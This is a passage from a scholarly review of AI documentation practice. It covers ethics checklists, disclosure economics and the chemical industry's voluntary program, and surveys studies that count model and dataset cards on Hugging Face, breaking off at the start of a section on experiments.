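Critics of ethics checklists worry that people will treat a completed list as ethical clearance. One participant in the study by Madaio and colleagues had seen something similar in software security, where people ticked off every item and wrongly concluded that their product was secure. Another said that product managers have an incentive to look as if they have done the right thing, and a finished checklist would help them do so.

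Deon and ALTAI both give some grounds for this worry. Deon's users can put a green badge on their project's page whatever their answers were. A company could show customers a flattering ALTAI chart, even though the expert group declines to guarantee that a system meets the requirements.

Madaio and colleagues tried to make it harder for teams to tick boxes without thinking. They set no numerical thresholds and told teams to "scrutinize" their plans and define their own criteria. But a team that wants an easy pass can choose easy criteria, and a reviewer then has no fixed standard for showing that it fell short. Thresholds would be easier to check, but they would also be easier to game and wrong for many products. Better wording probably can't solve this, because so much depends on whether the team wants to find problems.

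Defenders of checklists reply to the critics that a checklist gives individuals standing to raise a concern. An engineer who objects unprompted risks being seen as a troublemaker, but raising a concern in response to an item about harm is just part of completing the checklist. Participants compared this to the "big red button" of software security. One said that after their company introduced accessibility checks, a single person's request for a review was enough. Madaio and colleagues also cite research showing that after hospitals introduced surgical checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons were more likely to listen.

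But in the accessibility example, teams kept releasing faulty products for a while before they began to hold them back. The checks gave people the authority to raise problems largely because the company took the checks seriously. Someone who installs Deon on their own gets a list of good questions but hardly any additional authority.

The objection and the reply can both be right because they apply to different teams. Even a clumsy checklist can help when someone is already worried but hesitates to speak, while a team with no worries will mostly just tick the boxes. DrivenData more or less concedes this when it says its items are for "good-faith actors who take their ethical responsibilities seriously". A checklist could still plausibly help in an indifferent team with one uneasy member, but probably only if someone in authority has told the whole team to use it.

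### Using a checklist only to spot issues

Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, respond to the worry about box-ticking by limiting the checklist's role. In their training course, small groups use it only to spot ethical issues in an invented project. The groups then match the issues to ALTAI's seven requirements, choose up to eight practical measures from a long catalogue, and look for conflicts, such as audit logs that improve accountability but threaten privacy. Because the checklist is only the first of four tasks, participants can't easily mistake completing it for ethical clearance.

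The checklist has three questions for each ALTAI requirement, including "Can human supervisors intervene in or override the system's outputs?" Prégent and Grinbaum left it incomplete on purpose and expect users to add to it. In one exercise, a self-driving taxi collecting a patient from a hospital blocks an ambulance for two minutes, until a remote operator moves the taxi. The question about supervisors would point a team towards part of the problem, since the operator could intervene but did so late. Somebody would have to learn from the hospital that ambulance drivers switch off their sirens at that entrance, because no question on the list covers it.

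Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven pilot sessions with more than 400 people in total, but did not measure what anyone learned. They noticed informally that people with the same checklist and the same case raised different issues. Lawyers quickly raised privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with robustness and safety. Some technical experts focused on a single technical problem and neglected the rest. Participants also struggled to turn an issue into a practical measure, and a list of questions does little to help with that. Only one session, with 15 people, was for AI researchers and engineers, and more than half of all participants were engineering students. Participants also had a facilitator who questioned hasty conclusions, and a team filling in a checklist the week before a launch is unlikely to have one.

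## Theory of who documents when nobody has to

DrivenData wrote its checklist for people who already take their responsibilities seriously. Economic research on how sellers disclose quality offers a reason to expect everyone else to start documenting eventually, even without a law. If buyers assume that a seller who discloses nothing has the worst product, every seller with a better one has a reason to disclose. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

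### Why silence might not last

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or state a minimum, but may not lie. A seller with seven apples would get a better price by saying "at least seven" than "at least six", so buyers who hear "at least six" conclude that there are exactly six. If they hear nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by telling the whole truth, even with no competitors. Paul Milgrom reached the same conclusion in the same year.

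The argument also works for a market with many makers. Suppose that the quality of AI models runs evenly from 0 to 100 and that each maker knows its own model's quality. Publishing a model card costs nothing, buyers can check it, and they pay exactly the quality they expect. If nobody publishes a card, every model sells for the average, 50. Makers above 50 gain by publishing, which leaves only models between 0 and 50 without cards, so buyers now pay 25 for those. Makers between 25 and 50 then gain by publishing too, and the price of an undocumented model falls to 12.5. This continues until everyone except the very worst maker has published. In general, if makers below some quality q stay silent, buyers pay q/2 for a silent maker's model. A maker exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so

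q = q/2

which is true only when q is zero.

If AI developers behaved like this, nobody would need to require documentation. But *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the result, and several fit AI badly. For example, quality has to lie on a single scale, but a model can work well for one group and poorly for another. Many datasets and models are also free, so "price" has to mean something looser, such as downloads, citations or goodwill.

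Grossman's assumption that sellers cannot lie is also strong. He justifies it by assuming that buyers can easily check a claim after the sale and hold the seller to a guarantee. That works for the weight of a diamond, but not for a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor, because nobody can say precisely what "best" means. A model card that calls a model "robust" makes a claim closer to the doctor's.

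### What keeps makers silent

Even a small cost stops the process early. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 added a cost of disclosure to the model, as Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out. If a model card costs its maker 10, the maker at the threshold gets q − 10 by publishing and q/2 by staying silent:

q − 10 = q/2, so q = 20

Makers whose models have a quality below 20 don't document them. Buyers aren't fooled, because they pay 10 for these models, which is the average quality of the group. Jovanovic showed that when cost is the only reason for silence, compulsory disclosure wastes money. The fact that some makers don't document is therefore a weak argument, on its own, for requiring them to.

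The case for a rule is better if many buyers draw no conclusion from silence. Suppose that 80% of them assume that an undocumented model is average, at 50, while the other 20% reason as before. If the price reflects the average of what buyers would pay, a silent maker gets 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × q/2, which is 40 + 0.1q. With the same cost of 10,

q − 10 = 40 + 0.1q, so q ≈ 56

More than half of all makers now stay silent, including a few whose models are better than average. The undocumented models have an average quality of about 28 but sell for about 46. Trusting buyers overpay the most, and their trust makes silence profitable.

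*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested in a laboratory whether people read silence as bad news. In its game, a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver, who then acted on the information or its absence. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act, which the experiment also measured, were accurate on average, so they were mostly right to expect to benefit from withholding. How much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs.

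The receivers made their mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. Someone who downloads an undocumented dataset is in a similar position, since they may never learn which of their later problems came from it. Still, a laboratory game is very different from a company choosing a supplier, and professional buyers may well be more suspicious. Dranove and Jin offer some evidence from real markets. Highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones say nothing, and restaurants usually did not display their hygiene reports until regulators required them to.

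Makers may also not know their models' flaws. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. As Smith explains it, Dye's answer is that investors can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news. Suppose model cards are free and every buyer is sceptical, but half of all makers have never tested their models and can't prove it. The untested models have an average quality of 50, which raises what buyers will pay for any undocumented model. Makers who know their model's quality is below about 41 can then hide among those who don't know. If only a fifth of makers haven't tested their models, the threshold falls to about 31.

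This seems to describe disaggregated evaluation particularly well. Many developers have no group labels for their test data, so a missing table of results by group could mean either bad results or no results. Ignorance can also be deliberate. Dranove and Jin cite work suggesting that a drug company might study side effects less if it had to publish everything it found. A developer who fears an awkward result has a similar reason not to run the test, even when publishing is voluntary.

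Legal risk makes matters worse because it costs flawed makers the most. Smith notes a common criticism of the basic model, that everyone pays the same cost to disclose. Suppose that a card still costs 10 to write but also exposes its maker to a legal risk worth (100 − q)/5, which is nothing for a perfect model and 20 for the worst. Even if all buyers are sceptical,

q − 10 − (100 − q)/5 = q/2, so q ≈ 43

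and the threshold has more than doubled from 20. The makers of BookCorpus would have faced this kind of cost had they answered the question about consent. The law can also push the other way. Managers of listed companies often disclose bad news, and one explanation is that shareholders may sue them for sitting on it. Whether legal risk discourages documentation therefore depends on whether courts are harder on a flaw that a developer wrote down or on one it concealed.

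Some disadvantages of documentation fall mainly on the best makers. If a datasheet reveals an unusually good source of text, competitors can collect the same text. Smith's notes show that firms tend to withhold good news when it would encourage rivals to produce more. A missing datasheet may therefore conceal something valuable, which makes it even harder for buyers to know what to infer from its absence.

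### A team's own costs and benefits

All these cases follow one adoption rule. A team documents its work when

B > C

where B is the benefit to the team itself and C is the cost to it. B includes sales, citations, reputation and whatever the team learns from answering the questions. C includes staff time, legal risk and help to competitors.

The rule leaves out H, the harm a document would prevent to third parties, who neither made the system nor chose it. If C is 10, B is 6 and H is 20, society would benefit from the document, since B + H is well above C, but the team won't write it. In Bender and Friedman's invented example, the patients in Abuja have no dealings with the supplier of the language filter, so they can't pay it to write a data statement or switch to another supplier. H affects the decision only if the team cares about such people or somebody makes it pay for hurting them.

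Unraveling doesn't solve this problem, because it works only for qualities that buyers will pay for. A bank may pay more for a model that predicts defaults accurately, but perhaps not for one that comes with an explanation of its errors about people the bank turns away. Reputation is only a partial remedy. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when firms fail to regulate themselves. Each firm therefore has an incentive to leave the effort to others.

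The rule partly supports the claim that the teams that document will mostly be careful ones. Careful teams already know many of the answers, which lowers C, and they have less to be embarrassed about. But a large, famous company may have a high B, however careful it is.

### Why a useless document can look useful

Self-selection makes it easy to misjudge the effect of documentation. In an invented example, careful teams have a harmful incident in 2% of their projects and other teams in 10%. Only the careful teams write model cards, and the cards have no effect. A researcher who compares the incident rates of documented and undocumented projects will wrongly conclude that model cards prevent four in five incidents.

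Adding more projects to the study won't reduce the error, because it comes from which teams chose to write model cards, not from chance. Controlling for a team's size or budget helps only to the extent that these correlate with carefulness, which is difficult to measure. Randomly assigning teams to write model cards would be more informative, as would following the same teams before and after something outside their control led them to start.

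The bias can also make documentation look less useful than it is. Suppose the teams that adopt it are those in trouble, with an incident rate of 20%, and it halves that rate to 10%. If other teams also have a rate of 10%, comparing the two groups would show no benefit.

### The chemical industry's voluntary program

Both kinds of selection matter in Responsible Care, a program that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association started in October 1989. The industry had a poor reputation, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

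Members of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, but companies could stay out of the association. The program resembled an ethics checklist in some ways. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no level of performance. They required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" of no set size, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress each year, no outsider had to verify it, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

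King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions reports that American plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same part of the industry. To measure how well known a company was, they asked business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

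The companies that joined were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals, and they polluted more than others in their part of the industry. This fits poorly with the idea that volunteers are the conscientious companies. King and Lenox had predicted that heavy polluters would join, reasoning that they had the most to gain from advice and from the "smoke screen" of membership, since a shared standard makes good and bad companies look alike to outsiders.

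Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but that comparison relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They were therefore cautious about saying that the program did harm, and more confident that it hadn't helped members improve faster. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately. The codes covered more than emissions, so members might have done better on something else, such as preventing accidents.

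Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed self-selection more directly, with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used *instrumental variables*, factors that affect whether a company joins but should not affect pollution at the plant under study. Characteristics of the company's other plants can serve this purpose. The method works only if that assumption holds, but it avoids simply comparing volunteers with everyone else. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list this study and King and Lenox's among those that found voluntary programs counterproductive, but note that other researchers consider such programs quite effective.

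Responsible Care is useful evidence about voluntary rules that nobody checks, but it is only partly comparable to AI documentation. The program asked companies to change how they ran their plants, whereas a model card mainly asks for information, which can help readers even if the developer changes nothing. A company could also join without revealing anything new about itself, so membership is better for hiding poor performance than a model card with real test results. A model card with blank or vague sections would be a closer match. Researchers could measure the program's results only because the law required plants to report emissions, and AI developers have no comparable duty to report the harm each published model causes.

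### How the practice could spread anyway

Some of King and Lenox's results also fit the opposite view, that a practice can spread well beyond the people who first choose it. The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest the program may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing attention to the companies outside it. Other things were changing too, so this is only one interpretation.

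They also describe how a program without penalties could work in principle. Chief executives are embarrassed when their peers see their company lagging. Managers may come to see a practice as a normal part of the job, and companies copy what works for others. In AI, an engineer who has written model cards at one company may expect to write them at the next, and might not weigh B against C at all.

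Buyers could matter even more. The table extends the earlier example to show the quality below which makers stay silent, for different costs and shares of trusting buyers.

| Cost of a model card | 80% of buyers trusting | 20% of buyers trusting | No buyers trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 33 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 0 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

When most buyers are trusting, eliminating the cost of producing the card lowers the threshold only from 56 to 44. Reducing the share of trusting buyers to 20% lowers it to 33, even if the card costs as much as before. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that templates and automation will do less than hoped unless readers also begin to rate undocumented work lower. Readers might do so once most models have a card, because a missing one is then easier to notice. In that case early adoption by careful teams could lead to wider adoption, and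 evidence of self-selection in the first few years wouldn't prove the optimists wrong.

The voluntary programs with the best records have usually had outside help. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which could count on a government regulator to act against a plant that ignored it. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programs rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Responsible Care moved in this direction. It had a compulsory security program with outside verification by 2002, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), and required outside certification for all participants from 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

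### Predictions that data can check

The two views lead to different expectations about AI documentation.

| Evidence | If documentation stays with self-selected teams | If norms and buyers spread it |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of documents in public repositories | Well-known organisations write most of them, and the share of documented projects levels off | The share keeps rising, including among small and obscure developers |
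| Sections within a document | Developers fill in easy facts and leave out limits, harms and consent | The awkward sections gradually catch up |
| Behaviour of reusers | People choose undocumented work about as readily as documented work | People avoid undocumented work or demand answers |
| Large companies' scores for openness | Scores fall when disclosure becomes costly, for instance because rivals could learn from it | Scores hold up, because customers and peers would punish a decline |

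None of these patterns would be conclusive by itself. For instance, blank sections might mean that developers are hiding something or that they never ran the tests.

Compulsory documentation is a better test of whether the documents prevent harm than voluntary uptake is. In the invented example with 1,000 teams, the overall incident rate is 8.4%. If a rule makes the other 800 teams write model cards too and the cards are useless, the overall rate stays at 8.4%, although the gap between documented and undocumented projects disappears because no undocumented ones are left. If writing the cards halves the incident rate of those 800 teams, the overall rate falls to 4.4%.

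## Counts of documentation in public repositories

Hugging Face is the obvious place to check these predictions because it hosts millions of models and datasets and anyone can download their cards. The share of its models with any card rose from about 43% in 2022 to 67% in 2025. But there is little sign that more of those cards discuss what the models do badly.

### How researchers count

Each model or dataset on the site has its own folder, called a *repository*, and the site displays the folder's README.md file as its card. Researchers get a list of every public repository, download the cards, and use a program to search them for headings or keywords. For example, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) took a mention of CO2 as a sign that a card had a section on environmental impact. The search results give a *completion rate* for each section, which is the share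 of cards with that section filled in, whatever the quality of the text. Researchers can compare this rate with the download figures the site publishes.

When a program counts documentation, nobody checks whether an answer is true, and the program can easily count a blank section as an answer. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) covers a random sample of 378 model cards from July 2022. About 52% of the cards had a heading for intended use, but 31% had the heading with nothing under it. Placeholder text causes a similar problem, because some model-training software also generates a card with phrases like "More information needed" under the headings.

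Even counts made by reading the cards by hand may not show how well each card describes its model. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, first tried to judge this, but their raters disagreed too often, so they used 22 yes-or-no questions about whether the information was present. One card got a "yes" for describing the model's expected input with little more than the words "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", which leaves unclear whether the model can handle social media posts or transcribed speech. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a program that finds people, bags and faces in images, got the same "yes", although it states that the program may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in the dark.

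### The first counts

On 1 October 2022, Hugging Face had 74,970 models from 20,455 accounts. Liang and colleagues found model cards for 32,111 of the models, or 42.8%. Their paper also gives the share as 44.2%, which doesn't match its counts. The cards came from 6,392 accounts, so more than two thirds of the accounts had published none.

About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. The evaluation sections tended to give overall scores without the disaggregated results that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted. Only 2% of cards covered environmental impact, and model-building software had generated about 85% of those sections. Completion rates were rising for the training and environmental impact sections and falling for the others.

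Dataset cards were rarer than model cards. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. About 58% had a card file, but nearly half of those files were empty, so only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with any text. A quarter of the accounts had written all of these cards. Hugging Face recommends five sections for a dataset card, and 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Even in the cards for the top 100 datasets, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

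Popular datasets do less well when researchers look for the contents of a full datasheet. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, turned the datasheet questions and a few others into a checklist. They applied it to 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository. They first presented the study in 2023, so it covers roughly the same period as the other early counts. Very few datasets had even half of the information on the checklist. Nearly all the pages described tasks for which people had already used the data, but only two said what the data was unsuitable for. Of the 38 datasets about people, two had information on consent. None of the 100 had an erratum. An erratum might have told users of BookCorpus about its duplicates.

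The study also suggests that a site's design strongly affects what gets documented. All 50 datasets on OpenML and UC Irvine stated a licence, compared with 12 of the 25 on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to the fields that each site builds into its pages. However, a licence is easy to supply, and a field for "harms" might only attract more placeholder text.

### Counts since 2024

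In *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025), Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues removed placeholder text before counting and found considerably less documentation. They identified 456,545 ready-to-use models on Hugging Face in June 2024. Of these, 15.9% had documentation of evaluation, 2.2% of risks, limitations or bias, and 0.7% of carbon emissions. About one model in a thousand had all three. Individuals, rather than companies or other organisations, had uploaded nearly 88% of the models.

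A closer analysis covered 7,092 models whose size and training data were public. The odds that a model's card covered risks were about two and a half times as high if the card also reported an evaluation. Testing may reveal risks worth writing down, or conscientious developers may do both, and this comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

The pattern was different among 789 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by their average score on six tests. Models that scored one standard deviation higher had about 53% lower odds of having their risks documented, after adjustment for size, team and other characteristics. Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that a narrow focus on performance can undermine accountability. This is plausible, since documenting risks did not improve a model's rank. But only about 69 of the models (8.7%) had any documentation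 of risks, so the estimate is based on few cases. Developers who compete for the top places may also differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

Most models now have a card of some kind, and almost all of the most popular ones do. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models, with a median length of 238 words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, and 75.2% of the 500 had fields that the paper classed as safety-specific.

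*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) provides a more recent count of what the documentation contains. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model and what its makers have disclosed about it. Erfan and colleagues used a program to generate one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. About 73% named a licence and 39% a dataset, but only 16.7% listed technical limitations and 9.8% a safety risk assessment. Nearly every record had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Some of the placeholder text may have come from the program itself.

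Recent figures for datasets are more limited. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face, of which 12.9% had a task label and 10.2% a language label. These labels are for search, and a dataset without them may still have a good card. But a missing language label is the kind of gap that worried Bender and Friedman, and adding the label would take seconds.

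### Why the figures disagree

The table shows how far apart the results can be, even for roughly the same topic.

| Count | Date of data | What the researchers counted | What qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues | 2022 | 132 model documents from several sources | A reader found some discussion of bias or ethics | 35% |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 model cards | Keywords for a limitations section | 17.4% |
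| Chakraborti and colleagues | June 2024 | 456,545 usable models, with or without cards | Text on risks, limitations or bias, without placeholders | 2.2% |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | The 500 most downloaded models | Safety-related keywords | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | A program extracted technical limitations | 16.7% |

Part of the gap comes from different denominators. The 17.4% found by Liang and colleagues is a share of model cards, and would be about 7.5% as a share of all models. Chakraborti and colleagues also counted models without cards, which lowers their figure. They report finding far less risk documentation than Liang and colleagues even after allowing for this, and attribute the remaining difference to placeholder text.

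The choice of models matters at least as much. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that, of 100 model cards from Hugging Face, over 90% included evaluation metrics and roughly 60% covered out-of-scope uses. Taken alone, this sample suggests that documentation was in fairly good shape, but in the 2024 count only 15.9% of usable models had any evaluation.

Software can also miss documentation that exists. Erfan and colleagues report that none of their 97,940 records stated an intended use. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues had found text under that heading in about a fifth of the cards they read, so the program used by Erfan and colleagues probably failed to extract this information.

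It is difficult to tell whether discussion of limits has become more common, because the 2022 figure of 17.4% and the 2026 figure of 16.7% cover different sets of models. The later count leaves out rarely downloaded models, which should raise its figure, and includes models without cards, which should lower it. It seems safe to say that cards have become much more common, but nobody has shown a matching rise in discussion of limits.

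### Counting downloads instead of uploads

Most of the models and datasets in the early counts had no documentation, but most downloads went to those with documentation. The 42.8% of models that had cards received 90.5% of model downloads, and the 30.9% of datasets that had non-empty cards received 95.0% of dataset downloads. On average, people downloaded a documented model about 13 times as often as an undocumented one. 82 datasets accounted for 80% of all dataset downloads.

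The best defence of voluntary documentation is that a missing card does little harm if nobody uses the model, and a great many uploads attract almost no interest. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) narrowed about 2.7 million repositories to 967,002 that were at least six months old and large enough to be real models. Only 7% of these had two or more likes. The share of all uploads with documentation is therefore a poor measure of the practice, because it includes models that even their uploaders may have forgotten.

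This defence is weakened by the fact that any text counts as a card. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards in 2022, 39% had a limitations section. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so if the 39% rate held across those downloads, about 35% of all downloads would have come with a limitations section. This rough estimate is probably too high, since less popular models had limitations sections less often. Nearly nine in ten of the limitations sections in the top 100 also contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model is not intended for production. These disclaimers may protect the developer more than they inform the reader.

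Download counts are also an imperfect measure of how much a model's documentation matters. Wu and colleagues point out that they include automatic retrievals by software. A company's testing system might fetch one model thousands of times, while a clinic might download another once and use it for years. The clinic's download barely affects the total, but a missing warning could harm its patients most.

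Popular models may get cards because they are popular, so the figures do not show that documentation attracts users. Of the 50 Hugging Face cards that Bhat and colleagues read, the site's own staff wrote at least four on behalf of the models' creators. Liang and colleagues also tested the effect of a card directly by adding cards to models that lacked them.

Model cards can cover most downloads even when developers choose for themselves whether to write them. Fewer than a third of the accounts wrote all the model cards in 2022, but these included the makers of most of what people used. That thousands of other accounts documented nothing hardly matters to someone choosing a well-known model, but it matters more for the hope that writing a card would make developers in general reflect on their work.

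### Whether popular models have better cards

Across the whole site, more popular models tend to have better documentation, as would be expected if users valued it. In 2022, the cards of the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards, and 47% had an evaluation section, compared with 15.4% of all cards. Wu and colleagues compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the least popular four fifths and found that the popular models had longer cards, more code examples and more links to software and research papers. They also cite Jones and colleagues, who scored documentation quality from 0 to 5 and found that the 1,000 most downloaded models scored higher than the 1,000 least downloaded.

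Bhat and colleagues compared 20 model cards from the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face with 30 from the next 270, and found no significant difference in what the cards covered. The samples were so small that the comparison would usually have missed a gap of 20 percentage points on any one question. But Chae and colleagues got a similar result with 500 models. They counted words related to safety and governance in each card, and downloads explained less than 1% of the variation.

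These results are less contradictory than they seem. Bhat and colleagues sampled only from models with more than 5,000 downloads a month, and Chae and colleagues only from the top 500, so every model in both studies was popular. Popularity can separate models that people use from models that everyone ignores, yet be a poor guide to which of two popular models has the better card. The studies also measured different things. Code examples and links make a model easier to use, but a developer can provide many of both without mentioning any risks.

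Among the top 500 models, the number of safety-related words in the cards varied by developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained many, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Chae and colleagues conclude that demand does not drive this kind of documentation. This counts against the prediction that customers will reward candour, at least on a site where the products are free.

The study by Bhat and colleagues is probably most useful on self-selection where it compares model cards from different sources. Hugging Face labels every README file a "model card", even if its author has never heard of the idea. Developers on GitHub, a general site for sharing software, have to adopt the format deliberately. The GitHub cards included more of the recommended information, as did those from companies. The Hugging Face cards were, on average, about as informative as ordinary GitHub README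 files that never mention model cards, and only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. Applying the label to every README evidently did not lead developers to document their models as thoroughly as those who had chosen the format.

Links to research also suggest that a researcher wrote the documentation. Erfan and colleagues found technical limitations in 49% of the records that cited both a paper and a dataset, but in only 7% of those that cited neither. Researchers already have to discuss limitations in their papers, so copying a paragraph into the card takes little effort. However, Bhat and colleagues found that about a third of the documents in their study linked to an academic paper without summarising its key information.

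### What happens to documentation when people copy a model

Many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of others. Developers fine-tune a model, compress it to run on cheaper hardware (*quantization*), or merge it with another. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot.

Laufer and colleagues found that parent models' cards were, on average, about twice as long as those of their direct descendants. About 30% of the derived models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The phrase appeared in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) but not in those of merged or quantized models, which suggests that particular software packages insert it.

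Almost every model with a recorded parent or child had a card, even if it was only a few characters long. This may be partly an artefact of how Hugging Face collects labels. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the site often reads a model's labels from the header of its card, so a developer who records a parent will often have created a card file to do it.

A short model card can be adequate. Someone who compresses a model without otherwise changing it has little to add, and a link to the original card may be more reliable than a copy that soon goes out of date. But that link may be missing. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a method for tracing a model's ancestry from its weights, explains that the field for naming a parent is optional and that nobody verifies it. It cites Horwitz and colleagues, who found no documented parent for more than 60% of the site's models, though some of those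 are presumably original models with no parent to name. The field can also be wrong. In September 2024, promoters presented Reflection-70B as a breakthrough fine-tuned model until outsiders compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims did not hold up.

Even when a fine-tuned model links correctly to its parent's card, the test results on that card are for the parent and may not hold for the fine-tuned copy. Only the developer who did the fine-tuning can rerun the tests before release, and that developer is often an individual with no budget for it.

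Conditions of use can disappear too. Laufer and colleagues examined about 320,000 links between parent models and models derived from them, and found that the licence had changed in 15% of them, usually to a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the terms. The most common replacements for it in derived models were Apache 2.0 and MIT, two standard software licences with no such provisions. Some of these changes may breach the original terms. Someone who finds only the derived model would not know about the original restrictions.

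The problem again looks smaller when measured by downloads. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), about 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. Most downloads are therefore of original models or models modified once, although even one round of fine-tuning is enough to make an old test result unreliable.

### The argument about open-weight models

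Chae and colleagues argue that better model cards alone can't solve this. They focus on *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained model but not the code and data used to make it. A company that offers a model only through its own website can watch for misuse and block it. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do neither, so it has to include with the files whatever it wants later users to know or avoid.

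A model card can inform those users, but it can't forbid anything or settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. Some developers therefore add an *acceptable use policy*, a list of prohibited uses. Only 21.2% of the top 500 models mentioned one in their card or licence. Such a policy is hard to enforce unless users have agreed to it, and it can conflict with the licence. About 61% of the models used permissive licences, which let people do almost anything with them. Alibaba, for instance, has a usage policy for Qwen, but mostly releases the models under Apache 2.0 and doesn't mention the policy on their cards.

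Chae and colleagues also describe a problem of *hidden heritage*. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, or use another model's judgements as feedback. The new model can pick up the older one's faults and its tendency to refuse certain requests, but cards rarely disclose the connection in any standard way. The new model may share no weights with the older one, so the problem goes beyond a missing entry in the parent field.

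The proposal combines a safety card, a standard use policy and a revised Apache licence. The card would list the models and synthetic data used to develop a model, and describe how it behaved in realistic tests of misuse. The policy would set out prohibited uses of the model, and the licence would make the policy binding.

Chae and colleagues consider the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often burden businesses without helping consumers. They reply that the readers of model cards are technically capable developers, who can make better use of the information. This is a fair point, but it does less to address the burden on the people who write the cards. Most people who upload models are individuals, and many of them already leave a much simpler template blank. Chae and colleagues concede that developers will describe their own models favourably, and recommend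 outside audits and checks by the hosting site. They also think that having to keep three documents consistent would make selective disclosure harder, though a developer could be equally vague in all three.

The most practical suggestion may be for software to pass safety information from a model to its copies automatically. This would help where people forget to include the original warnings, and it would take the person making the copy almost no effort, but it couldn't supply results for tests that nobody had run on the new version.

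## Experiments on whether the documents change what people do

Counting documents shows what developers wrote, but not whether it changed anyone's decisions. Experiments can give better evidence because the researcher chooses who gets a document or a prompt, so careful teams can't select themselves into one group. The experiments on AI documentation are small, though, and they measure what people say, write or download, not whether anyone comes to harm.

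### Engineers with and without a datasheet

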